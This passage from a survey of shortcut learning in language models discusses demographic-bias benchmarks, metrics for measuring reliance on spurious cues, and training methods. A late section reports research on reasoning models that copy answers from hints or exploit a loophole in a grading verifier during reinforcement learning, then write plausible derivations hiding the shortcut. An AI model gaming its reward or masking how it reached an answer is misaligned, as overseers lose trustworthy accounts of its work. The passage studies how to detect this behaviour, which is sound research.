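The three reversed tests differ in severity. When the label produces the feature, the test token always points to a wrong class. In the selection test, every text is an exception to the typical pattern. In the confounding test, the token always departs from the hidden factor, but the hidden factor isn't the true label. If Grunenwald and colleagues generate that factor as they do in training, it matches the true label in 75% of cases in a two-class task, and a model that relied entirely on the token would score about 25%. The same model would score 0% on the test for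 label-produced features, so one can't rank the three causes by their raw scores.

The environments must also share the same rule for producing labels, or a model would have no stable relationship to learn. Grunenwald and colleagues change only how closely the token follows the hidden factor and keep the factor's effect on the label fixed. They also keep the classes balanced in both environments and in the test, since the strength of the shortcut could otherwise change by accident. With p_c fixed at 0.9, moving from equal classes to a 70/30 split would raise ρ to 0.955 for one token and lower it to 0.794 for the other, as it did for "Bayesian" and "Pineapple".

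## Demographic cues as the unwanted feature

Many researchers worry less about planted keywords such as "Pineapple" than about shortcuts in which a model judges a text by the gender, race, age or religion of the people in it. These demographic cues are harder to study than planted keywords.

Demographic cues occur naturally, so nobody chose how strongly they correlate with the label. A biography can also reveal that its subject is a woman in several ways, such as her name, her pronouns or a mention of her husband, so no single deletion removes every cue. A pretrained model already has associations with these cues before it is trained on the task, as it may have with Morgan Freeman's name. Finally, demographic facts are sometimes relevant to the label, unlike "Pineapple" in judging whether a film is good. For example, whether a remark is abusive can depend on the group it is about.

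### Bias in Bios

De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Bias in Bios*, collected 397,340 English biographies from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They searched for lines that open with a name followed by "is a" and a job title, and kept the 28 most frequent occupations, from professor (118,400 biographies) to rapper (1,406). The task is to predict the occupation from the rest of the biography. Their made-up example begins "Nancy Lee is a registered nurse". The classifier receives only the text after that sentence, which says that she graduated from Lehigh University and has years of experience in areas such as weight loss surgery and patient support, and should predict "nurse".

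The core feature is the person's occupation, and the label comes from the biography's first sentence. The unwanted feature is gender, which the researchers inferred from the English gendered pronouns in the text. They reason that the subject, or someone who knows the subject, usually writes the biography, but they couldn't check this. They also coded gender as binary, which they acknowledge erases people who fit neither category. So a result about "gender" on this dataset is about male and female language in online biographies.

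Gender and occupation are naturally correlated in the data, since nearly every occupation has more of one gender than the other. Women make up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data. A classifier based only on which words appear in a biography recognised 71% of the male surgeons but 54.5% of the female ones, so women made up only 11.6% of the surgeons it got right. De-Arteaga and colleagues then removed first names and swapped the other explicit gender words, such as "she" for "he". The classifier changed its prediction for 5.5% of biographies, which shows that it used these words at least some of the time.

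De-Arteaga and colleagues also tried deleting first names, pronouns and titles such as "mrs". They then trained new classifiers to guess gender from the remaining text, using equal numbers of men and women from each of 21 occupations so that knowing the occupation wouldn't help. A classifier based on word occurrence was right 65.5% of the time and a neural network 68.2%, compared with 50% for random guessing. Words such as "women", "husband" and "mother" helped most. The researchers conclude that deleting every word that correlates with gender would not be feasible.

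Deletion can also fail because of what a model learned about words in earlier training. One occupation classifier was trained on biographies without the word "she", yet it gave the word a lot of weight when it appeared at test time. The researchers attribute this to the classifier's word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent word meanings and came from earlier training on other text.

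Some of the remaining gender information may be legitimate evidence about occupation. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that men and women might specialise in different areas of the same job. If female surgeons more often work in one branch of surgery, the name of that branch is a gender cue but also a good reason to answer "surgeon".

For a cleaner test, *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks et al., 2024) resampled the biographies into two sets. The "ambiguous" training set contains only male professors and female nurses. The balanced test set has equal numbers from all four combinations of gender and profession.

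| Group | In the ambiguous set? | Share of the balanced set | Answer based on gender alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male professors | Yes | 25% | Professor (correct) |
| Female nurses | Yes | 25% | Nurse (correct) |
| Female professors | No | 25% | Nurse (wrong) |
| Male nurses | No | 25% | Professor (wrong) |

A classifier that used only gender would score 100% on the ambiguous set and 50% on the balanced set, because those are the rates at which gender and profession co-occur. The researchers chose profession as the core feature, but the training data don't show this, since the ambiguous set's labels would also suit a task of recognising gender.

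Ordinary training produced the shortcut. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier on the ambiguous set, using Pythia-70M, a small language model. On the balanced set, its answers matched gender 87.4% of the time and profession 61.9%. When the two conflicted, its answers therefore matched gender about three quarters of the time. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) and *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) use the same pair of sets to test ways of removing a feature inside a model.

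The resampled task is much further from real biographies than the original dataset, because it has two professions with very different vocabularies and a perfect link between gender and job. Grunenwald and colleagues use a milder version with ten pairs of professions, some as similar as attorney and paralegal. In each pair, one profession is mostly male in the original data and the other mostly female. People of the typical gender make up 99% of each profession in one training environment and 80% in the other, and the test set contains only people of the atypical gender.

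Even then, Grunenwald and colleagues flip 25% of the training labels, as they do with their planted tokens, to keep the core feature from dominating. If the flips are random, the true profession matches 75% of the training labels and gender matches about 74.5% or 65%, so profession is still the better predictor.

### BBQ

For *BBQ*, Parrish, Chen and colleagues (2021) wrote their own dataset, the Bias Benchmark for QA. It has 58,492 multiple-choice questions about stereotypes in the United States, covering nine categories such as age, religion and disability, plus two that combine race with gender or with socio-economic status. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-role Debates as Feedback for Bias Mitigation in LLMs* (2024), the combination of race and gender has 15,960 questions and sexual orientation has 864, so an average over all questions mostly reflects the large categories.

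For each template, Parrish and colleagues chose a stereotype that at least one source had documented as harmful. They accepted Wikipedia pages and personal blogs as sources, as well as research articles and news reports. They then wrote a short scene about two people who differ in the relevant attribute. In one scene, a girl and a boy stay behind after a maths class to talk to the teacher. The model has to say who is bad at maths or, in a paired question, who is good at it. It can choose the girl, the boy or an answer meaning "unknown".

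The scene alone doesn't give enough information to answer either question. Parrish and colleagues call this an ambiguous context, and the correct answer is "unknown". (In the ambiguous set from Bias in Bios, every text has a correct profession, but it is unclear which feature the labels reflect.) A disambiguated context adds the missing information, for instance that the boy found the class too easy while the girl was scared of failing. Other versions reverse the roles.

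| Context | Question | Correct answer | Stereotyped answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene only | Who is bad at maths? | Unknown | The girl |
| Scene only | Who is good at maths? | Unknown | The boy |
| The girl is struggling | Who is bad at maths? | The girl | The girl |
| The girl is struggling | Who is good at maths? | The boy | The boy |
| The boy is struggling | Who is bad at maths? | The boy | The girl |
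| The boy is struggling | Who is good at maths? | The girl | The boy |

The core feature is what the text establishes about the two people, including whether it establishes anything, and the shortcut is the stereotype. Parrish and colleagues decided which answer counts as stereotyped. To check the correct answers, five crowd workers rated a sample from each template, and the researchers edited the template if fewer than four agreed with the intended answer.

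The researchers also chose how often the stereotyped answer is correct. In BBQ's disambiguated contexts it is correct exactly half of the time, so the stereotype doesn't help a model find the correct answer. In the ambiguous contexts it is never correct. A model therefore can't pick up the stereotype from BBQ's answers. If it prefers stereotyped answers anyway, it must have learned the association in earlier training, which a test with a meaningless planted token can't detect.

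To measure the preference, Parrish and colleagues define a bias score. For the disambiguated contexts it is

s = 2 × (stereotyped answers / answers other than "unknown") − 1

A score of 100% means that every answer naming a person follows the stereotype, and −100% means that every such answer goes against it. A model that answers every disambiguated question correctly scores zero. For the ambiguous contexts they compute the same quantity and multiply it by the error rate:

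s_AMB = (1 − accuracy) × s

Suppose a model answers 100 ambiguous questions and gives 60 "unknown" answers, 30 stereotyped answers and 10 opposite answers. Then s is 2 × 30/40 − 1 = 0.5, the error rate is 0.4, and the score is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%. Since every answer that names a person is wrong in these contexts, the score always equals the share of stereotyped answers minus the share of opposite ones, here 30% − 10%.

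Because the questions are paired, a model's tendency to pick a particular word isn't scored as stereotyping. A model that always picks "the girl" gives the stereotyped answer to one question and the opposite answer to the other, so it scores zero. But a model can also score zero if it follows one stereotype and reverses another in the same category. Parrish and colleagues warn that a score near zero on such a small set of templates doesn't prove that a model is unbiased.

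BBQ is still used, though not always with this score. *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026) instead reports accuracy on the two kinds of context. In ambiguous contexts, accuracy measures how often a model wrongly names someone, but not whether those errors favour the stereotype. When Parrish and colleagues tested UnifiedQA, a leading question-answering model at the time, its accuracy in ambiguous contexts was identical for religion and nationality, but its errors followed the stereotype much more often for religion.

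UnifiedQA's answers also depended on how the text referred to a group. It relied on gender stereotypes more often when choosing between names such as "Robert" than between labels such as "man", and it responded differently to "Black" and "African American". A test that uses one of these cues may therefore miss bias that another would reveal. Parrish and colleagues call names a "highly imperfect proxy" for race and gender, and separately analyse the templates that use them.

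Some of the stereotypes also match real differences between groups. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) gives an example from BBQ in which a 72-year-old sits at the back of a concert hall and their grandson asks for a seat at the front. The question asks who was hearing impaired, and the correct answer is the grandson. Parrish and colleagues accept that older people are more likely to have trouble hearing. If the text didn't mention seating, the 72-year-old would be the more likely answer, but the correct answer in BBQ would still be "unknown", because a group average doesn't establish a fact about one person.

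That seems right for a question about who was hearing impaired. It is more debatable for the BBQ questions that ask who "probably" or "likely" has some property, since an average can be relevant to a probability. The crowd workers accepted "unknown" for these questions too, but that answer still depends on a judgement about how much evidence one needs before saying something about a person.

Lamb and colleagues adapt BBQ to test focus instructions. They treat an attribute such as age as the spurious feature and the stereotyped answer as the label associated with it.

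### CivilComments

In *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) released 1.8 million online comments labeled for toxicity. They define a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make someone want to leave a conversation. The comments come from English-language news sites and date from 2015 to 2017, according to *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023).

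Crowd workers also labelled about 450,000 of the comments for the groups they mention, such as genders or religions. The dataset marks the comment "What do Black and LGBT people have to do with bicycle licensing?" as non-toxic and as mentioning both groups. The workers could also recognise a phrase such as "people who do not believe in any god", which a search for the word "atheist" would miss. These labels record whom a comment mentions, and the writer may not belong to that group.

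The core feature is toxicity, and the unwanted feature is the mention of an identity group. Crowd workers labeled both, with up to ten people rating most comments. The dataset stores the share of raters who chose each label. *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* converts that share to the majority view, so a comment that four out of ten raters find toxic counts as non-toxic.

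The correlation occurs naturally in the data. Borkan and colleagues found that 8.0% of all comments were toxic, but the share was much higher among comments that mention certain groups.

| Comments that mention | Number | Share toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,429 | 13.7% |
| Men | 44,484 | 15.0% |
| Transgender people | 2,499 | 21.3% |
| Heterosexual people | 1,291 | 22.8% |
| Homosexual people | 10,997 | 28.4% |

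The co-occurrence rate of 0.284 is lower than the 0.9 of many planted keywords but well above the 0.08 for comments in general. The odds that a comment is toxic are about 4.6 times as high if it mentions homosexual people. Most of these comments are harmless, so a classifier that looked only at the mention would be most accurate if it labeled them all non-toxic. When a classifier combines the mention with other evidence, however, the mention can tip a borderline comment into the toxic class.

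Most work on shortcuts in this dataset needs a fixed set of groups. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of datasets for testing models under distribution shift, uses eight: male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and White. It divides the comments that mention each group into toxic and non-toxic, which gives 16 overlapping subsets, and scores a model by its lowest accuracy on any of them. The comment about bicycle licensing, for example, belongs to two subsets. Comments that mention none of the eight groups belong to none. The crowd workers also labelled mentions of disability, but there is no subset for them.

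The division by toxicity is necessary because most comments are harmless. A classifier that called everything non-toxic would be 92% accurate overall, but it would score 0% on each of the eight toxic subsets. Low accuracy on a non-toxic subset suggests that the classifier flags harmless comments that mention the group. *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization* (2021) takes good accuracy on the worst subset as a sign that a model doesn't tend to treat the mention of a group as evidence of toxicity.

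With demographic cues, the core feature is harder to separate from the shortcut than in film reviews with a planted keyword. "They should go back where they came from" is abuse if "they" refers to immigrants, but harmless if it refers to library books. A classifier that ignored every mention of a group would miss this difference. The labels may also contain the bias that researchers want to detect. If raters are quicker to see toxicity in comments about gay people, a model that reproduces their judgement will look accurate. Borkan and colleagues list bias among raters as a possible source of the problem, and say that their method assumes reliable labels.

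As a check, Borkan and colleagues also used about 77,000 artificial sentences, half of them toxic. The sentences come from templates that combine 50 identity terms with simple statements that are clearly toxic or clearly harmless, which is close to planting a keyword. The researchers compared two versions of the toxicity classifier from Perspective API, a service that scores online comments. The real comments revealed more bias than the artificial ones, and more variation between groups, although the groups that fared worst were similar in both. The researchers suggest that simple sentences mainly expose large biases tied to particular words, while real comments cover more of the ways people talk about a group but may also have noisier labels.

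## Measuring reliance on a shortcut, and what increases it

A model's accuracy on a test set depends on how well it uses the core feature, how much it relies on the shortcut, and how often the shortcut is right in that set. To separate these, experimenters test the same model on sets that differ in how often the shortcut is right.

### Test sets with different co-occurrence rates

Lamb and colleagues use five kinds of test data. The rates below are for SMNLI, their set of sentence pairs in which genre is the spurious feature.

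| Test set | Link between genre and label | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| Same rate | As in training | 1/3 |
| Higher rate | Most pairs have the label tied to their genre | 0.9 |
| Lower rate | Few pairs have the label tied to their genre | 0.1 |
| Flipped | Most pairs have one particular other label | 0.9 for the new pairing |
| Unseen values | Three genres that are absent from training | The same rates as above |

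With two labels, the lower-rate set and the flipped set are the same, because if 10% of the reviews containing a keyword are positive, the other 90% are negative. With three labels, the sets differ because the lower-rate set spreads the other 90% over two labels and the flipped set puts it all on one.

Lamb and colleagues train on balanced data, so "flipped" here means the reverse of the pairing that the model learns from their focus instructions. In most other studies, the shortcut feature usually appears with a particular label in the training data, and the flipped set reverses that pairing.

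Suppose a model follows a keyword on 40% of film reviews, whatever the review says. It judges the other 60% by their content and gets 95% of those right. If the keyword points to the correct label in a share ρ of the test reviews, then

accuracy = 0.4 × ρ + 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.4ρ + 0.57

The model's accuracy is 0.93 at ρ = 0.9, 0.77 at ρ = 0.5 and 0.61 at ρ = 0.1. The slope of accuracy against ρ is the share of reviews on which the model follows the keyword. Two test sets are enough to calculate it, and here it is (0.93 − 0.61) / (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.4.

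One test set isn't enough to measure reliance on the keyword. A second model that ignored the keyword and got 77% of all reviews right would match the first model's accuracy at ρ = 0.5 but score 16 points lower at ρ = 0.9.

Real models probably follow a cue more often when the text is hard to judge, so a figure such as 40% is an average across easy and hard examples. The test sets may also differ in difficulty. In SMNLI, changing the rate means drawing different sentence pairs, and if contradictions are harder to spot in government texts than in fiction, accuracy will change for reasons unrelated to the shortcut.

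Testing a model on unseen feature values, such as a magazine that never appeared in training, mainly checks whether it can still do the core task on unfamiliar material, because it can't have learned which label goes with that magazine. Category shortcuts, such as the countries and cities that Zhou and colleagues use, are an exception because a model can apply them to new names.

### Worst groups and edited cues

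Worst-group accuracy needs only one test set. The tester sorts the texts by correct label and spurious feature value, computes the accuracy in each group, and reports the lowest one:

worst-group accuracy = min over (y, s) of P(f(x) = y | Y = y, S = s)

The model in the example gets 97% of reviews right when the keyword agrees with the label and 57% when it doesn't, so its worst-group accuracy is 57%. This holds at any ρ between 0 and 1, because changing ρ changes only the sizes of the groups.

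This is a big advantage over average accuracy, but the smallest group is often tiny. If a group has 100 texts and the model's true accuracy on it is 57%, the measured accuracy will typically be off by about five points. A low score also doesn't prove that the model uses the shortcut, since one group may contain harder texts.

Editing only the cue avoids that problem because it compares the model's answers on two versions of the same text. If a tester swaps the keyword for its opposite in every review, the example model changes its answer on exactly the 40% of reviews where it follows the keyword. A tester can edit a keyword or a name this way, but not a genre.

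Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, score such edits with a measure they call Anti-Correlated Accuracy Change (ACAC). They also built ActorCorr, the film-review dataset with planted actor names. For each class, they take the accuracy with the original name and subtract the accuracy with the actor who points to the wrong label. ACAC is the average of the two differences:

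ACAC = ½ × [(Acc_orig(pos) − Acc_anti(pos)) + (Acc_orig(neg) − Acc_anti(neg))]

They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on reviews, 0.3% of which contained planted names. The table gives its accuracy in percent, averaged over four training runs.

| Reviews | Original actor | Actor tied to the correct label | Actor tied to the wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 84.09 | 96.78 | 54.30 |
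| Negative | 69.91 | 87.41 | 33.43 |

The differences are 29.79 and 36.48 points, so ACAC is 33.14 points. For comparison, suppose the keyword model from the earlier example gets 95% of reviews right when they contain no keyword. Its ACAC would be 95 − 57 = 38 points, slightly less than 40 because the model would have got some of those reviews wrong anyway.

ACAC averages signed differences, so effects in opposite directions can cancel. Grunenwald and colleagues found this in a model they had trained to discard cues whose link with the label varies. Putting the name of Morgan Freeman, the "positive" actor, into negative reviews lowered the model's accuracy by 0.148. Putting the name of Adam Sandler, the "negative" actor, into positive reviews raised it by 0.051. ACAC is (0.148 − 0.051) / 2, or about 0.049, which makes the names appear to have almost no effect.

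Cancellation can also change which model looks better. With a milder setting of the same training method, Grunenwald and colleagues got differences of 0.124 and −0.001, for an ACAC of 0.061, which is worse than the stronger setting's. Averaging the absolute differences instead gives about 0.063 for the milder setting and about 0.100 for the stronger one, which makes the milder setting better.

The signed average does help in one case. If a model treated any inserted celebrity as a good sign, its accuracy would rise on positive reviews and fall on negative ones, and an ACAC near zero would be correct because the model hadn't learned the difference between the two actors. It is safest to report both class differences, as Grunenwald and colleagues do.

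Pooling the edited and unedited reviews into one test set makes reliance on the shortcut even harder to see. The ordinarily trained model scored 0.759 on unedited reviews, 0.870 when the actor matched the label and 0.574 when he didn't. It scored 0.739 on all three sets combined, only slightly below its 0.755 on held-out data from the training distribution.

### Why a test needs a positive control

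A model may score the same on every test set because it detects the cue but doesn't rely on it, or because it can't detect the cue. If a model can't distinguish formal from casual writing, its equal scores don't show that it has learned to avoid a shortcut, and a more capable model trained on the same data might use that shortcut.

A positive control checks that an effect appears when it should, so the experimenter needs a condition expected to make the model use the spurious feature. She could train a copy of the model to predict that feature, such as whether a review is formal or casual. Lamb and colleagues' instruction to focus on the spurious feature can serve the same purpose without a separate copy. If a model gives the label tied to a genre when told to use genre, and the true label otherwise, it can detect genre but doesn't rely on it unless told to.

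Even the models that Lamb and colleagues specially trained do badly under this instruction on genres absent from training. They expected this, because nobody had taught the models which labels go with the new genres. A failed attempt to control a model therefore doesn't always mean that the model can't detect the feature, and the experimenter has to work out which step failed.

The core task needs a similar check, because a model that guesses at random in a two-label task scores 50% at every co-occurrence rate and so shows no accuracy drop.

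### Predictivity and availability

How much a model relies on a cue depends on more than the co-occurrence rate. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity, or how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, or how easily a model can extract it from the input.

To vary the two separately, they generated artificial data. Each example had a core feature and a shortcut feature, each a single number whose sign indicated one of two classes. The core feature indicated the correct class 90% of the time, and the shortcut did so at most that often. A random procedure then mixed both numbers into a list of 100 numbers, and the network received only this list. To make the shortcut more available, the researchers scaled up its contribution to the list, in some experiments to 64 times that of the core feature.

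They tested the trained networks on 900 new points, spread evenly so that the two features disagreed on half of them. If ŷ is the network's answer (+1 or −1), and z_s and z_c are the shortcut and core features, their measure comes to

reliance = |average of ŷ × sign(z_s)| − |average of ŷ × sign(z_c)|

A network that always follows the shortcut has a reliance score of 1, and one that always follows the core feature scores −1. Even the best possible classifier for the data may rely partly on the shortcut, because the two features can carry separate information. Hermann and colleagues therefore subtract that classifier's reliance from the network's and call the difference shortcut bias.

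When the two features were equally predictive, networks preferred the more available one. When the difference in availability was large enough, they preferred the shortcut even though it was less predictive. The bias was larger in networks with more layers. It was small in linear networks, which can only add up weighted inputs, and larger in nonlinear networks, which include practically all modern language models. The researchers also proved, for two-layer networks and under several simplifying assumptions, that linear networks don't have this bias and that a common type of nonlinear network does.

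Another version of the test used images of a circle and a square. The colour of each shape gave a clue to the class, and its size was the measure of availability. A standard image network relied too much on the larger shape, even when its colour was the less reliable clue.

None of these experiments used text, but the distinction still seems useful for language benchmarks. It could explain why a keyword repeated throughout a review might have more effect than a single mention with the same ρ. However, nobody can set the availability of a writing style as precisely as Hermann and colleagues set a multiplier, so researchers working with text mostly guess at availability before an experiment or use it to explain the results afterwards.

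A shortcut's availability and predictivity may also be hard to separate in a trained model. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) uses its own measure of availability, which rose as the shortcut became more predictive. On bird images with more than one shortcut, the measure could miss one that the network learned later than another.

A shortcut's availability is relative to that of the core feature, so anything that makes the core feature harder to use should also increase reliance on the shortcut. Grunenwald and colleagues find this effect with noisy labels and, less consistently, with pairs of similar professions.

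### Stronger cues, more frequent cues and a few counterexamples

Zhou and colleagues compared many kinds of text cue at several strengths. Besides the Yelp and beer reviews, they used texts from the emotion dataset GoEmotions labelled neutral, amusement, joy or excitement. In the version with a planted word, "honestly" appears in none of the neutral texts, a third of the amusement texts, two thirds of the joy texts and all of the excitement texts. As with Yelp, the strength λ multiplies these shares in the training data.

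Every model was then tested on two sets in which the link between cue and label was at full strength. One set had the same link as the training data, and the other reversed it, so on Yelp "honestly" appeared in every one-star review and in no five-star review. The table gives the difference between the two scores in points of macro F1, which combines false alarms and misses for each label and then averages over the labels. A model that ignored the cue would show a difference of about zero. The beer rows use beer reviews and the rest use GoEmotions.

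| Cue | BERT, λ = 1 | λ = 0.8 | λ = 0.6 | Llama2-7b, λ = 1 | λ = 0.8 | λ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Honestly" | 48.1 | 20.2 | 4.8 | 32.0 | 23.5 | 7.1 |
| A synonym of "honestly" | 33.7 | 9.6 | 4.1 | 8.4 | 5.2 | 2.8 |
| Country or city | 42.7 | 14.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Formal or casual | 49.1 | 20.4 | 11.6 | 35.9 | 18.6 | 12.8 |
| Shakespeare or Hemingway | 45.1 | 31.3 | 16.2 | 31.3 | 21.2 | 7.7 |
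| Beer: aroma or appearance | 12.8 | 5.4 | 2.6 | 1.0 | 4.7 | 1.5 |
| Beer: opinion of the aroma | 21.1 | 5.6 | 2.8 | 2.5 | −0.3 | −0.3 |

BERT used every cue. Its reliance on them fell much faster than their strength, λ. For the cue "honestly", lowering λ from 1 to 0.8 cut the difference by more than half, and at λ = 0.6 only a tenth of it remained.

Zhou and colleagues checked this with SHAP, which estimates how far each word pushes a model towards or away from a label. On Yelp reviews at λ = 1, "honestly" pushed BERT towards five stars with a SHAP value of 1.58, while other words averaged close to zero. At λ = 0.8, the value for "honestly" was 0.53.

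In BERT, style cues lost their effect more slowly than the word "honestly" did. At λ = 0.6, the difference was 16.2 points for Shakespeare and Hemingway and 4.8 for "honestly". This is probably partly because rewriting the texts in those styles made their emotion harder to identify. At λ = 1, BERT's accuracy on the test with the familiar link was 91% for texts with "honestly" but 74% for the Shakespeare and Hemingway texts. According to Hermann and colleagues, a weaker core feature would make a model more likely to rely on even a subtle shortcut.

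Llama2-7b has about 60 times as many parameters as BERT and was usually less affected, but being larger or newer did not reliably protect a model. When the cue was the opinion of the aroma, the difference was 22.6 points for the newer Llama3-8b and 2.5 for Llama2-7b. When the cue was formal or casual writing on Yelp, the differences were 25.1 and 3.0 points. Zhou and colleagues suggest that better models may notice subtle cues that weaker ones miss.

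The largest difference for any Llama model, 56 points for Llama2-13b with "honestly" on Yelp, deserves little weight. Its variance is listed as a division error, which suggests only one run succeeded. The model also rated only 17.6% of unmodified reviews correctly, which is below chance for five ratings.

The row for countries and cities shows why a positive control matters. This cue hardly affected Llama2-7b at any strength. The model can surely identify Austria as a country and Tokyo as a city, but it may not have learned during fine-tuning to connect that distinction with the emotion labels. Zhou and colleagues had no condition to distinguish this possibility from one in which the model learned the link but didn't use it.

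A model's reliance on a cue also depends on how often the cue appears, separately from how well it predicts the label. When Eshuijs and colleagues put the actors' names into 1% of the training reviews (about 250), GPT-2 relied on the names almost completely and misclassified every test review in which the name pointed to the wrong label. Even names in 0.1% of the reviews had a clear effect. So a cue can be too rare to affect overall accuracy much and still override the other evidence in the texts that contain it.

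Grunenwald and colleagues found a weaker and less regular pattern with ordinary training on the same kind of data. ACAC was 0.186 with names in 5% of reviews, 0.160 at 10% and 0.291 at 25%. They trained only a final layer on top of a frozen language model, which probably limits how strongly a rare name can affect the answer. The names in their data were also slightly less reliable, because 15% of them pointed to the wrong label in half of the training data.

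A few counterexamples weaken a shortcut without removing it. BERT learned MNLI's word-overlap rule even though about 11% of the relevant training examples contradict it. Eshuijs and colleagues varied the share of counterexamples directly, with each actor appearing in only 0.1% of the training reviews, or about 25. When one in five of those reviews, or about five per actor, belonged to the opposite class, accuracy still fell by 4 points on reviews with the misleading actor.

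### Newer training methods

Developers now train language models to write whole responses, often using comparisons between better and worse ones. Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, planted irrelevant patterns in the data for three training methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate good responses. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it to favour the better of two responses. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) trains it on single responses, each marked as good or bad.

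Shuieh and colleagues planted two types of pattern in the training data. In one, every affected good response contains something unnecessary, such as a date, that the bad response lacks. In the other, the good responses come from an unusually narrow range, such as maths problems whose answers all lie between 1 and 5. The pattern affected either 10% or 90% of the training data. They trained 162 models, one for each combination of nine patterns, these two proportions, three methods and three Llama models of 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. The table gives the average accuracy in percent over the three model sizes, first with 10% spurious data and then with 90%.

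| Task and pattern in the good responses | SFT | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths: contain a certain word | 55.1 → 56.7 | 77.5 → 78.1 | 80.2 → 80.7 |
| Maths: answer between 1 and 5 | 53.8 → 64.3 | 78.7 → 77.9 | 80.0 → 75.1 |
| Questions on a passage: contain a certain word | 46.6 → 46.9 | 30.5 → 30.7 | 31.1 → 30.6 |
| Questions on a passage: contain a date | 39.9 → 42.3 | 31.1 → 30.2 | 30.4 → 31.7 |
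| Questions on a passage: answer in the last 70% of the passage | 43.9 → 32.0 | 30.5 → 30.1 | 30.2 → 29.0 |
| Questions on a passage: always "no answer" | 46.5 → 10.8 | 30.9 → 28.4 | 30.7 → 20.0 |

As the share of spurious data rose from 10%, SFT had the largest falls in accuracy on questions about a passage, as Shuieh and colleagues note. In maths, its accuracy never fell and in one case rose by ten points. They conclude that DPO and KTO can be relatively robust in maths and that SFT holds up better on questions about a passage. This matches the accuracy levels, but those differences were already there with 10% spurious data.

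SFT also involved more training, with three passes over the data at a higher learning rate, while DPO and KTO used one pass. SFT may simply have changed the models more, in both good and bad ways.

Planting an unnecessary word or date made almost no difference to accuracy, but the models may still have learned the pattern, because a model that adds a pointless date to every answer can still answer correctly. Measuring reliance would require counting the dates, or checking whether the model prefers a wrong answer with a date to a right one without. The "no answer" pattern lowered accuracy much more, but the model may just have learned to give the response it saw in most of its training examples. It's also unclear how much the first 10% of spurious data lowered accuracy, because there was no condition without any.

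In a third task, models had to write text under constraints such as a maximum sentence length. On two of its three patterns, SFT models scored zero at both rates, so their scores were stable only because they couldn't do the task.

### Removing the hint from a reasoning model

Reasoning models write out a chain of steps before they answer. This gives them a new way to hide a shortcut, because a model can take the answer from a hint and then write a plausible derivation. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, identify such cases by removing the shortcut and checking whether the answer still passes. They do this in three settings:

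- With an explicit hint, the prompt states that "a Stanford professor thinks" the answer is such-and-such, and gives the correct answer.
- With an implicit hint, the answer appears without comment. In maths problems, it is the question's index number. The researchers train the model on such problems with reinforcement learning, which rewards it for correct answers, so that it can discover the pattern.
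- With a biased verifier, the questions are normal but the program that grades the answers during training has a loophole. In maths it accepts any number divisible by 5, and in a code-reasoning task any answer containing a "2".

To test for reliance on either kind of hint, the researchers deleted the hint and asked the question again. If the model was right with the hint and wrong without it, they counted the original response as shortcut reasoning. For the biased verifier, they kept the response and graded it again without the loophole. They used three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading systems of 2026. In the model whose performance they plotted, training with implicit hints brought high rewards, but the model failed when the hint was missing or misleading.

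This is the same idea as editing a keyword in a film review, and it has a clear advantage over reading the model's explanation. But it tests whether the model needed the hint, and a model may use a hint it didn't need. If the model copies the professor's answer to a problem it could have solved itself, the response counts as faithful.

These tests can also overcount shortcuts. Suppose a model ignores the hint and solves a problem half of the time. If it gets one attempt in each condition, half of its correct answers with the hint will be paired with a wrong answer without it, and the test will count them as shortcuts. Zhang and colleagues chose hard maths problems, so this could matter unless they averaged over several attempts. With the biased verifier, an honest mistake counts as a shortcut if the answer happens to be divisible by 5, as about one in five whole numbers are.

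Zhang and colleagues then looked for signs of the shortcut in the reasoning itself. They stopped the model after each step, forced it to answer, and measured how concentrated its probabilities were for the next token (a word or part of a word):

C = Σ p(i) log p(i), summed over every token i in the vocabulary

C is zero when the model is certain of the next token and becomes more negative as the probabilities spread out. Confidence tended to be high from the early steps in responses that failed the removal test, whereas it rose gradually in the others. A score based on this pattern ranked a randomly chosen shortcut response above a randomly chosen faithful one in 78–95% of cases for maths and roughly 64–77% for code. GPT-4o, a larger model that read only the written reasoning, did worse in almost every comparison.

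The researchers also tested two leading reward models, which score responses for use in training, on a mixture of correct and incorrect responses, half of which used shortcuts. Among the responses the reward models accepted, the rate of correct answers was higher than the rate of faithful reasoning by 9.4 points in maths and 7.15 in code. Training on such scores could therefore reinforce a shortcut even when the scores track correctness well.

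## Changing the training data or the training objective

Ordinary training favours a shortcut when it lowers the average error on the training data. Developers can change this by altering the data or the quantity that training minimises. The methods differ mainly in what a developer must know or supply. Some need a label for the spurious feature on every training text. Others use the texts that a first model gets wrong, edited copies of the texts, or data from several sources in which the shortcut varies in strength.

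### Group labels

A developer who knows each text's group (its combination of correct label and spurious feature value) can rebalance the data, either by discarding texts from the large groups or by giving the small groups more weight. Feder and colleagues use this weight for a text with label y and spurious feature value s:

w = P(Y = y) × P(S = s) / P(Y = y, S = s)

Each review's weight is how often its combination of label and feature would occur if the two were independent, divided by how often it does occur. If two labels are equally common, two keywords are equally common, and the keyword appears with its usual label in 90% of reviews, those reviews get a weight of 0.56 and the exceptions get a weight of 5.

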